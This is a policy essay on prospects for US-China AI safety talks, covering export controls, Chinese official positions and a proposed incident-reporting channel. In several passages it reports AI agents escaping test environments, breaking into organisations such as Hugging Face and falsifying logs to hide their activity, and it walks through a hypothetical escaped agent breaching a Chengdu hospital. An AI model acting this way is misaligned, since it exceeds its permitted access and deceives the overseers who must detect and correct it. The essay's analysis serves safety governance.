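Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, has made the case most fully. He led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he accepts that a terrorist who built a biological weapon with AI could devastate both countries, and that preventing this will eventually take cooperation. But he thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists. He believes it sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up, and cites the 2024 Geneva meeting, where he says Chinese diplomats complained about export controls.

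McGuire also doubts that China would accept any limits. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He points out that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantial until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both governments. Nine months later, in 1963, they agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. China's leaders have never been through such a crisis.

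The September agreement is some evidence against him, because Beijing accepted an incident channel similar to the 1963 hotline without first going through an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis. However, the channel doesn't limit either country's AI, and it may not be working yet. VOA reports that McGuire told a panel after the summit that its results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on while China still believed it could catch up. He added that talks could still build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

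MacCarthy and Schonander want less ambitious talks that would not begin by negotiating limits, and they object to his goal of agreements that constrain both countries' AI development. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, considers scepticism appropriate after Geneva, but notes that a misused model can do catastrophic harm anywhere, whichever country it comes from. A government can want American chips and also fear AI-assisted terrorists. McGuire's evidence shows that Chinese diplomats prioritised chips in 2024, before either country had seen what the models of 2026 could do.

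### Promises nobody can check, and rules only one side obeys

McGuire writes that any agreement to limit China's progress would be "impossible to verify" and that China would probably break it. The risk of cheating matters especially to people who believe the leading country will win everything. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins". If he is right, a country that cheats on a slowdown gains an enormous advantage, and the country that complies may never recover.

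Trump makes the same argument against domestic rules. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that he has claimed stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States. In September he called the campaign for a government-led slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

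His objection applies to rules that only Americans follow. If each government could check that the other was complying, an agreement would slow both countries, so the objection to a joint limit depends largely on McGuire's claim that verification is "impossible." McGuire seems less certain than that, since he expects a much weaker China to keep an agreement for fear that superior American models could help Washington detect cheating. If they could, verification would be hard but possible. He does not explain how a model would find a secret training run.

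A government can safely make some promises without verifying that the other side keeps them. For example, a government that agrees to report AI accidents gives up no capability if the other government fails to report its own.

A rule that slows only American companies would not necessarily end the American lead. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next major model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. He called this "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. In May, McGuire estimated that China was eight months behind the United States. By that estimate, if every American company waited six weeks and no Chinese company did, the United States would lose less than a fifth of its lead. Trump's objection is much stronger against a year-long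 slowdown, which could erase the lead.

The belief that the leader wins everything is open to question. *A Costly Illusion of Control* in The Cairo Review traces it to a zero-sum story in which the first country to build something like artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what humans can, gains a decisive strategic advantage. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Nobody in the debate has shown how large a lead would be decisive, though a country that waited for proof might get it too late to act.

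### The lead as protection

Bessent said on 20 November that American AI companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The company with the most capable model can find software weaknesses first and have them fixed before anyone else can exploit them.

In April, Anthropic said that its Mythos Preview model had found security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, one of them 27 years old. Instead of releasing the model, it gave about 40 technology companies early access to look for flaws in their own products. Amodei estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos in six to twelve months, according to Tech Times (2026). If a Chinese company had been level with Anthropic, defenders would not have had this head start. On 3 December, after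 the US government and eight technology companies called for a rapid move to new forms of encryption, the blogger thezvi warned in *AI #197* that AI would gain capabilities nobody had planned for. He wrote that some of these would be terrifying if American companies' closed models were not far ahead.

Mythos is good evidence that a lead can protect people, but it protected only some of them. Tech Times reports that the White House blocked a plan to give about 70 more organisations access and that most of the world's central banks and governments had none. Such protection also ends when competitors catch up, and it does nothing about dangerous models built in the United States, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Bessent's argument addresses the danger of foreign misuse, but not Bauschard's question of why anyone should assume that the United States will still control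 AI if it becomes powerful enough to decide the contest between the two countries.

### Talking from strength

During the Beijing summit in May, Bessent told CNBC that the United States could pursue AI talks with China "because we are in the lead", Tech Times reported. A commentary in Townhall (2026), a conservative news site, agreed, attributing the failure in Geneva to a lack of American leverage and saying that the United States now has it.

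McGuire argues that a longer American lead might bring China to an agreement. He prefers "maximum pressure", which would close the gaps through which Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle American computing power, and which he thinks could stretch the lead to 18 or 24 months. He expects that a China that far behind would fear American models enough to welcome even modest limits on them, and would accept limits of its own in return. Until then, he would keep any dialogue strictly to safety and refuse to discuss export controls. He rejects two alternatives. One is to loosen chip controls and hope that China behaves well, which amounts to what the Carnegie Endowment calls a "chips for safety" deal. The other is to wait for an AI disaster that frightens Beijing as the Cuban missile crisis frightened Moscow.

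It is unclear to what extent the 2026 talks resulted from American leverage. By McGuire's own account, China was already behind in 2024 and asking for relief from export controls, yet the Geneva meeting failed. According to Tech Times, the release of Mythos pushed AI onto the agenda in Beijing. China's fear of what the models could do may have mattered as much as its fear of falling behind.

Maximum pressure could also backfire through the security dilemma, in which one country arms itself for defence, its rival sees a threat and does the same, and both end up less safe. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises an earlier essay by Amodei for ignoring this problem. The criticism applies even more to McGuire, whose plan works only if Beijing sees American AI as a "profound risk" to its security. A frightened government might negotiate,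 or it might spend more on its own models and test them less carefully.

Amodei worried in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. If he is even roughly right, an agreement that must wait for a two-year lead could come too late. McGuire could answer that an agreement China ignored would not stop the swarm either.

### What Amodei and Altman ask of China

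Amodei wants the United States to slow AI development while keeping its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in September, though he did not insist on their order. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

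He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", but that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". He suggested a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he compared this limit to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and thought it barely achievable.

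Amodei argues that chip controls would preserve the American lead and so give companies room to slow down and develop their models more carefully, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A company with a six-month lead can use some of it for safety work without falling behind its rival. Anthropic was already making this argument before Amodei called for a slowdown. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. A later Anthropic paper forecast a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington tightened chip controls and stopped distillation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*.

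Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, is mostly about American law. He restates the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", praises the White House for agreeing to the incident channel, and writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He asked Congress to pass three bills tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to block China's remote access to data centres and to crack down on distillation, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He said this combination of domestic regulation and export controls would give Americans "the best of both worlds".

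China's gain is less clear. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in September what cooperation would look like if Washington wanted China's help on safety while restricting its computing power. China would benefit somewhat from a slower American frontier, which would reduce the risk to it of an American model escaping control. But the SALT comparison is weaker than Amodei suggests. The United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles when their arsenals were roughly equal, so neither had to accept a permanent disadvantage. Amodei would ask China to limit how fast it develops AI while it is behind and still denied the chips it needs to catch up. McGuire defends combining a limit with chip restrictions by noting that the two Cold War rivals never helped each other's nuclear weapons programmes.

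Other critics think the harm comes from Amodei's language. Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, accepts that the case for export controls may be sound, but expects few negotiators to agree to talks after hearing their country called a "grave danger". In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci would start with what both countries stand to lose. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of promoting an AI Cold War and quotes him telling CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China".

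His hawkish views have not won over everyone who wants to protect the American lead. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to get regulation that would favour it over its competitors. Trump rejected the September proposal outright.

Altman has said much less about China. According to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi*, he, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed Amodei's September essay in general terms but did not address its demands concerning China. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked at one level of capability before moving up to the next. The detailed summary in UA.News includes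 no request to China and no role for governments in enforcing the limits.

Without China, the limits are open to Trump's objection that only Americans would obey them. They would also be hard to turn into a treaty. OpenAI proposes to track a model's ability by how accurately it predicts the next piece of text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate this differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

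### Whether Trump would accept rules made with Xi alone

Trump's statements in Shenzhen seem to contradict each other. He told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to Interfax-Ukraine. But in his Fox News interview that week, he promised to work with Xi on reasonable rules, The Standard reported.

They could be reconciled if he accepts rules made with Xi but not global ones. The September agreement fits this reading, since it involves only two governments. So does his hostility to the word "globalist", which his supporters associate with international bodies. If this is his position, the United States is unlikely to support either the wider meeting that many scientists want or the globally applicable rules that Wang Yi proposed in October.

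But in the speech Trump also opposed anything else that could control or restrain the technology, and a cap agreed with Xi would restrain it just as a United Nations treaty would. His record fits better with a willingness to sign agreements that do not slow American companies down. An incident channel would not slow them down. Neither would human involvement in military decisions, which Bessent said had "nothing to do with competition", or the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that a company can abandon. A joint limit on the pace of development would slow them down, even with only two signatories.

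No government has published the rules that Trump and Xi have in mind, so Trump's remarks may not be a policy. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by ABC News before the September summit, thought a formal agreement might be "near impossible" but also unnecessary at that stage. She said the two presidents only had to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries, which would give their officials political room to work. The Townhall commentary proposed almost the same thing in May, calling for one sentence in a joint statement and an official on each side with the power to build on it. People who put the American lead first could accept this because it would not delay American companies.

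## What Chinese officials and scientists say they want

American arguments about the meeting depend heavily on guesses about Beijing's motives. Chinese officials have published their aims several times since 2023, and the main ones have hardly changed. They say they want AI to stay under human control, the United Nations to lead in governing it, and developing countries to have equal access to it. They also want the United States to stop restricting China's supply of advanced chips. Chinese scientists and policy scholars rarely challenge these aims in public, but they disagree about which AI systems need limits and how much cooperation with Americans is still possible.

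### The official position

The basic text is the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which Xi proposed that October. In it, Beijing asked developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It said every country, whatever its size, strength or "social system", has an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' progress, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The text names no country, but the complaint about coercive measures fits American export controls. The reference to social systems also bears on Amodei's plan for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards among themselves, which, combined with chip controls, looks very like the kind of exclusive group Beijing said it opposed.

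China made practical proposals later, in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), issued at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai. China called for countries to share information about AI safety threats and prepare emergency responses. It also suggested platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments, so that a test done in one could count in another. The plan lists those platforms under help for developing countries, but American and Chinese testers could use the same idea.

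Xi Jinping stated China's current position in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, which China Daily published as *Full text* (Xi, 2026). He called for early warning and emergency response systems, and for measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University's DigiChina, that this was his first known mention of loss of control specifically in AI. She warns that "control" can mean several things in Chinese policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. American and Chinese officials could therefore sign the same sentence about human control but understand their obligations differently.

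Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, sees a modest but real change in the same speech. She writes that safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' remarks on AI, but Xi placed it prominently. She thinks Beijing has found that a country with models near the frontier cannot claim to lead the world on AI without engaging with other countries' worries. She leaves open whether the change is opportunistic and whether any action will follow.

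China's preference for the United Nations is older and steadier. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) welcomed the two bodies that the UN had just created for AI, a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. The 2025 plan describes the UN as "the main channel". Beijing presents this as fairness to countries without frontier AI companies, and a UN process would give them a voice that a meeting of AI powers would not. But the 2023 initiative also calls for decisions by consensus and a "gradual approach". Because any government can block a consensus, a UN process run this way would also let China block rules it disliked.

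In July, Xi offered developing countries help with AI over five years. China would provide 5,000 places on training courses and seminars, open AI application centres with regional bodies such as the African Union, and enable 30 countries to use a Chinese AI system for weather warnings. He also encouraged open-source development. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research consultancy, told DigiChina that the popularity of Chinese open-source tools gives Beijing a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. That gives China a commercial reason to defend equal access, though governments in countries such as Kenya or Bangladesh may still find the offer better than any the United States has made.

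### Why Beijing ties safety to access

After asking in his speech for AI to stay under human control, Xi turned immediately to technology restrictions and urged countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI. In November the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun used almost the same words about the new American chip rule. He said Washington "keeps overstretching the concept of national security" and called the rule economic coercion, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*.

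Chinese officials argue that every country has an equal right to develop AI, so a measure that holds one country back is unjust even if it is called a safety measure. China's commerce ministry reasoned this way in May 2025, after Washington issued guidance against the use of advanced Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's. Shine's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'* reports the ministry's complaint that the United States was depriving other countries of their right to develop chips and AI. *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), a commentary on the website of Tsinghua's security centre (CISS), applies the argument to international rules, which it warns should not become an instrument of "technological containment".

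China also treats dependence on a rival's chips as a danger, so its view of safety includes a secure supply of computing power. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that each country wants to make sure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint".

The November rule threatened a large part of that supply. Chip suppliers now need a licence to sell to data centres that rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips provide, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before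 Trump summit* (2026). In the same article, Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council said export controls upset Beijing more than practically anything except perhaps Taiwan.

The US government frames all this differently. The Commerce Department said the rule brought controls on remote access into line with existing controls on shipped chips. Like McGuire, many Americans who want safety talks would keep chips out of them, because misuse of AI threatens both countries regardless of which has more chips.

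In practice, American officials do not keep safety and technology separate very well. Treasury and the National Security Council directed the chip rule, and Bessent runs both the Treasury and the American side of the AI dialogue. Another American official complained about distillation to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, at a ministerial meeting in Chengdu in July, according to a September report by the Financial Times journalists Olcott, Leahy and colleagues, which the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan carried in Arabic. A Chinese negotiator therefore has some reason to doubt that Bessent treats safety and technology as separate subjects.

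Beijing is also inconsistent. The Business Times describes an unwritten bargain behind the trade truce, under which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals. China thus used its control of a supply chain as leverage, which is what it objects to in the American chip rules. Arcesati mentions media reports that China may restrict foreign access to some of its open-source models. If it does so for security reasons, its case against "overstretching" will be harder to make.

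Beijing has not made chip relief a condition of talking, either. It agreed to the incident channel in September while chip controls were in force. Global Times (2026) reported that on 19 November, three days after the new rule, Xi asked Trump for closer coordination against AI safety risks. So far, the Chinese have evidently complained about chips and kept talking. Sun Chenghao sorts the subjects much as an American official might. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), he puts chips, models and export controls under competition, and AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and runaway agents under shared risks. He wants arrangements to deal with the shared risks while the competition continues.

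### Reactions to the American calls for a slowdown

Amodei's September essay called for both slower development of frontier AI and continued chip controls. Guo replied two days later that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

The day after the essay appeared, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published one of his own. He warned that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political security and critical infrastructure, and accused "certain nations" of using their lead to hinder other countries' innovation, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). A person close to Chinese regulators told Olcott and colleagues that the ministry was signalling room to discuss AI at the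 coming summit by showing that senior officials took AI's dangers seriously. Chen's essay also reads like another attack on Washington, but a government can blame a rival for a danger and still want to discuss it.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua had more reason than most to welcome Amodei's interest in cooperation, because her institute had been taking part in unofficial talks with Americans. Participants said both sides feared that very powerful systems might escape control. But Xiao told Olcott and colleagues that she was deeply worried and disappointed. She said Chinese safety experts wanted to work with the United States on frontier risks, but Amodei's essay suggested there was less room for this than they had expected. She thought tying these risks to national security made cooperation harder. She objected to the terms Amodei attached to a slowdown, but did not defend going faster.

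Sun made a related complaint about distillation. American security agencies had accused leading Chinese companies of it that month, and China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. In Sun's view, explaining China's progress as copying creates security fears and political pressure that block cooperation on frontier technology. He is probably right about the pressure, but an American official could answer that the copying caused it, so the argument depends on whether the accusations are true.

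Others in China think they would gain little from a slowdown. A person familiar with regulators' thinking told the Financial Times that strict controls now would not serve the national interest, because the country was still catching up. An executive at a Chinese AI company said that leading developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot hoped to build artificial general intelligence but assumed an American company would build it first. He said that whoever built it first would have to answer the ethical questions, while Chinese companies concentrated on closing the gap and making money.

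Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said in January that the government's "AI Plus" plan emphasises spreading AI through the economy over building general intelligence. According to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026), the plan aims for 70 per cent adoption of AI agents by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. These targets make it natural for the government to see the dangers of frontier AI as someone else's problem. That view becomes less convincing as Chinese models catch up. In September, the Associated Press described them as already equally capable by some measures.

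### The Hong Kong forum

The International AI Cooperation and GovernanceForum met at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in early December 2026. Senior Chinese AI figures there rejected Amodei's and Altman's calls to slow down, according to The Free Press Journal, citing the South China Morning Post.

Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount." He argued that regulators should focus on making systems trustworthy and not hold back progress over any single worry. But he would restrict systems that might exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

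Gao's exception could be broad. The OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environment in July had arguably exceeded their design limits, and a system that builds its own successor might change that successor's goals. The exception's scope depends largely on who decides what a system "might" do. Gao's rule would still differ from Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement, because it would stop particular systems and let everyone else develop AI as fast as they liked.

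Xue Lan, who moderated the session, pointed to a difficulty with any such rule. He warned that a company at the frontier may be unable to tell beforehand that its model is about to exceed a limit. A regulator who restricts only the dangerous systems may then learn too late which ones they are. In the reported remarks, Xue does not call for slower development, but his warning is one of the better arguments for it.

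Gong Ke took a third position, that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He described AI as an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature, and pointed to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not prevented innovation. He also wanted mandatory incident reporting.

The aviation comparison implies more regulation than his remark about market forces suggests. Aviation authorities approve an airliner's design before it carries passengers, and they can ground every aircraft of that type after a crash. An equivalent system for AI would require approval before release and let regulators withdraw models, which would slow some companies down regardless of market demand. The comparison is weakest at the point Xue raised, because engineers can usually calculate the load at which a wing will fail, whereas AI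 developers may not know where their models' limits are.

Gong said that for the incident channel, the two governments should agree on what counts as an AI accident and then decide which accidents must be reported. The September texts did not include these definitions. Gao also favoured cooperation with the United States, arguing that it would speed up AI progress. Many American advocates want cooperation so that both countries can slow down safely, and a joint programme that pleased Gao might alarm them.

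### Scientists who also serve the state

Gao's two positions are typical of China's science leadership. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is both the country's leading research institution and a government adviser on science policy, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. One of its members, an evolutionary biologist, has also sat since 2023 on the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national political advisory body. State-backed laboratories and expert committees give other scientists similar access to officials. The Politburo, the party's senior leadership, has held study sessions on AI, and DigiChina's *Forum* on a later session dates the first to 2018. Outsiders see only summaries of what leaders say there, so it is hard to know how far up the party any scientist's advice has gone.

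The same ties shape what experts publish. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) is the report of an expert programme led by Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works at Cambridge. The programme belongs to the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation. According to China Daily's *Hong Kong well-positioned to boost digital cooperation* (2026), the organisation's chair, Zhuang Rongwen, also directs the Cyberspace Administration of China. The contributors included several other Europeans and staff of Alibaba, Tencent and Chinese state bodies, but the writing group came entirely from Chinese research institutions and the conference itself. The report recommends a UN-centred system and criticises "export controls and technological blockades", much as the foreign ministry does.

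A scientist may agree with the government without having taken orders from it. The report backs its doubts about export controls with an article from Brookings, and plenty of Western researchers share those doubts. But Chinese scientists often use language similar to the government's. When 16 Chinese scientific societies called in April for an "open, fair, inclusive and effective" system of AI governance, their wording was close to the foreign ministry's 2023 phrase, "open, fair, and efficient". The same month, Zeng Yi told Senator Sanders's audience that prominent warnings about AI were not exaggerated. In July, he praised China's "whole-of-nation approach" in *China's AI initiative focuses on openness, risk management* (Zeng, 2026), published in Global Times. He may well believe both, but an American host cannot easily tell which views he would be free to change.

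Chinese scientists do criticise in public. According to the China Media Project, a leading Chinese AI scientist warned at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing that the AI sector had an unrealistic image of itself, while Xinhua's report on the event celebrated robots that served coffee and did backflips. But criticising an industry's hype is probably safer than criticising the government's position on chips, and a serving member of a state committee is unlikely to criticise that position in public. At July's Shanghai conference, Samm Sacks noticed that both academics and officials used careful language in the main speeches, while smaller sessions went deeper into how to govern AI agents.

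At the proposed meeting, formal statements by Chinese scientists would therefore mostly follow official policy, and organisers would learn more from closed technical sessions. Xue's remark about unpredictable limits, a technical problem that American developers share, is an example of what such sessions might produce. The ties that limit what these scientists can say in public also give them access to officials. Many leading American researchers are not independent either. They work for the companies whose pace is in question, so Gong's objection to people with vested interests applies to them.

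### What China would probably ask for

No Chinese official has published a list of demands for such a meeting, so any list has to be inferred from official texts and scholars' statements. Beijing would most likely want the agreed text to include a sentence against stretching the concept of national security to cover AI, which Xi has personally asked for. American officials would probably resist, because China would cite the sentence against every new chip rule.

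Beijing would probably press for a halt to new chip restrictions before pressing for the removal of old ones. It seems to have thought a halt was already in place, since Guo complained that the November rule broke an understanding between the two governments. It might also ask American officials to stop accusing Chinese companies of distillation, at least during the talks.

China would probably want the UN to endorse the result and developing countries to be present at some stage. It may not insist that they be there at the start, since Wang Yi proposed in October that Beijing and Washington discuss worldwide rules between themselves.

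If Gao's views reflect the government's, Beijing would find a cap on the pace of development much harder to accept than a rule about particular systems. His position on a state advisory committee makes his views better evidence than most, but he does not set policy. Agreement on incidents looks easiest to reach. Gong and Sun both want the governments to decide which events require a warning, Zhou Bo of Tsinghua wants clear conditions for contact in a crisis, and the 2025 plan already supports sharing information about threats. Sun also proposes regular discussions between officials and technical experts, which would give scientists a permanent place in the talks.

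Shared safety tests might come next, as participants in the unofficial talks named them as a possible area of agreement. China would also gain commercially, because foreign governments would find it harder to exclude a Chinese model that had passed a test they recognised. Beijing would defend the right to publish open-weight models for the same commercial reason. Schaefer expects China to tighten pre-release testing, so it might accept a common test for open-weight models but refuse a ban on publishing them.

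## The case for small steps taken in parallel

For now, some American analysts want roughly what Beijing seems most likely to accept from the talks: incident warnings and shared safety tests. They think neither government will concede enough for a meeting on limits to succeed. But they still want the two governments to talk, because otherwise each would have to guess how carefully the other's companies handle dangerous models.

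Jeannette Chu, who was the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, defends talks with China purely on grounds of US self-interest. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, she says that talks are "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives a reason for the talks to start small. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

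### "AI safety in parallel"

The phrase comes from *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment. Sheehan expects each government to regulate its own developers for its own security, whatever the other does, so the most important decisions will be domestic. He thinks contact between the two countries can still improve the safeguards each builds and show each what the other is doing.

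If American testers found a reliable way to detect a model that is trying to escape its operators' control, they could explain it to Chinese testers and ask for nothing in return. Chinese models would become safer, and Americans would benefit because an accident in China could reach them. But a test for a dangerous ability can also teach someone how to build that ability. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. The figures are illustrative, and nobody can measure safety that precisely, so officials would have to judge case by case. Where the details are too risky to share, he would have the two sides discuss their general approach to testing.

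Sheehan also thinks Americans could learn from China. Over four years, Chinese regulators have built a system of mandatory registration and testing for AI models, originally to control what AI put online. They now use it to require labels on AI-generated content and to restrict companion chatbots. He thinks Washington could study how the system works, though he does not want it to copy the censorship.

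The two governments can take these steps without trusting each other. If a Chinese official says his agency takes a risk seriously, the Americans cannot take his word for it, but a detailed conversation will often show whether his experts have worked on the problem. Sheehan calls this confidence in the other side's understanding, not its intentions, and admits that it guarantees nothing. A government can understand a danger and still neglect precautions, and one that discovers its rival is careless may decide to hurry.

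The approach also rules out bargaining. If Chinese officials offered more safety in exchange for chips, Sheehan would walk away, because he thinks a government that adopts safeguards only as a concession will not do the work properly. MacCarthy and Schonander agree, and cite the 2024 Biden-Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons. They say the two governments negotiated when and how to announce it, but each had its own reasons to keep humans in control.

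That example also shows that the approach depends on both governments already wanting the same safeguard. But each government might accept a slower pace of development only if the other did too, and Sheehan and his allies want to avoid such conditional promises for now.

### Experts who can talk to each other

In *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, Christina Knight and Scott Singer argue that someone "in Dalian, Dallas, or Delhi" could use AI to engineer a pathogen or attack a hospital network. MacCarthy and Schonander summarise their position as saying that technical experts from the two countries can and must cooperate on such risks. Knight and Singer suggest cooperating on a shared understanding of the risks and on the best ways to reduce them. Singer has written with Sheehan, and MacCarthy and Schonander cite both men with approval, so the agreement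 among these writers is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

The choice of experts may matter as much as the agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the failure of the 2024 Geneva meeting partly on mismatched delegations. Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted into politics and trade. McGuire, who thinks China came to Geneva for relief from chip export controls, would say that Beijing chose its delegation accordingly. Both explanations fit what happened, but organisers can fix only the mismatch. Bessent and He Lifeng, who lead the current arrangement, are matched in rank, but neither is a technical expert.

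Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, would go further. He thinks the dialogue could define red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander consider that too much for the next phase.

### The incident channel and one hospital

The incident channel agreed in September is the main small step so far. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, calls it a confidence-building measure, a voluntary arrangement that makes rivals more transparent to each other and so lowers the risk of accidental escalation. The channel has no means of enforcement. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua says in Lim and Kok (2026), *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that such a system only requires both sides to acknowledge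 shared vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first.

How well it would work depends on details that neither government has published. Suppose an AI agent escapes while an American company is testing it. Without orders from anyone, it enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu, copies patient records and slows down admissions.

The hospital's staff would see an intruder but would probably not know that it was an American AI agent, and the company might not know either. VOA reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Anthropic found out only afterwards that its models had compromised three organisations, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. The channel could therefore go unused because neither government knew there was anything to report. The same could happen in reverse,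 since the German Marshall Fund lists Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, among the models that have acted outside the intended scope of a safety test.

Once the company knew about the incident, it would have to tell Washington. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such a duty, a company's lawyers might advise it to finish its own investigation first, and by then the hospital could have spent a week looking for the wrong culprit. Companies will usually have the facts before either government does, and Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement was a key element missing from the proposal.

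**Deciding whether to report the break-in.** American officials would then ask whether the break-in was serious enough to report to Beijing. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country, so the Chengdu break-in would qualify as soon as the agent got in. Chan expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Under that standard, a break-in that only slowed admissions might not qualify.

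A low threshold for calls would produce many embarrassing ones about minor break-ins, but it would give the staff practice. A high threshold would keep the line clear for emergencies, but warnings would arrive after the damage. The governments could use both, with a routine written notice for any unauthorised access and an urgent call for harm. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would include deliberate attacks as well as accidents during AI research, and would have both countries' leaders told quickly about incidents that affect nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure. The governments would need to agree before an incident whether a single hospital is that critical.

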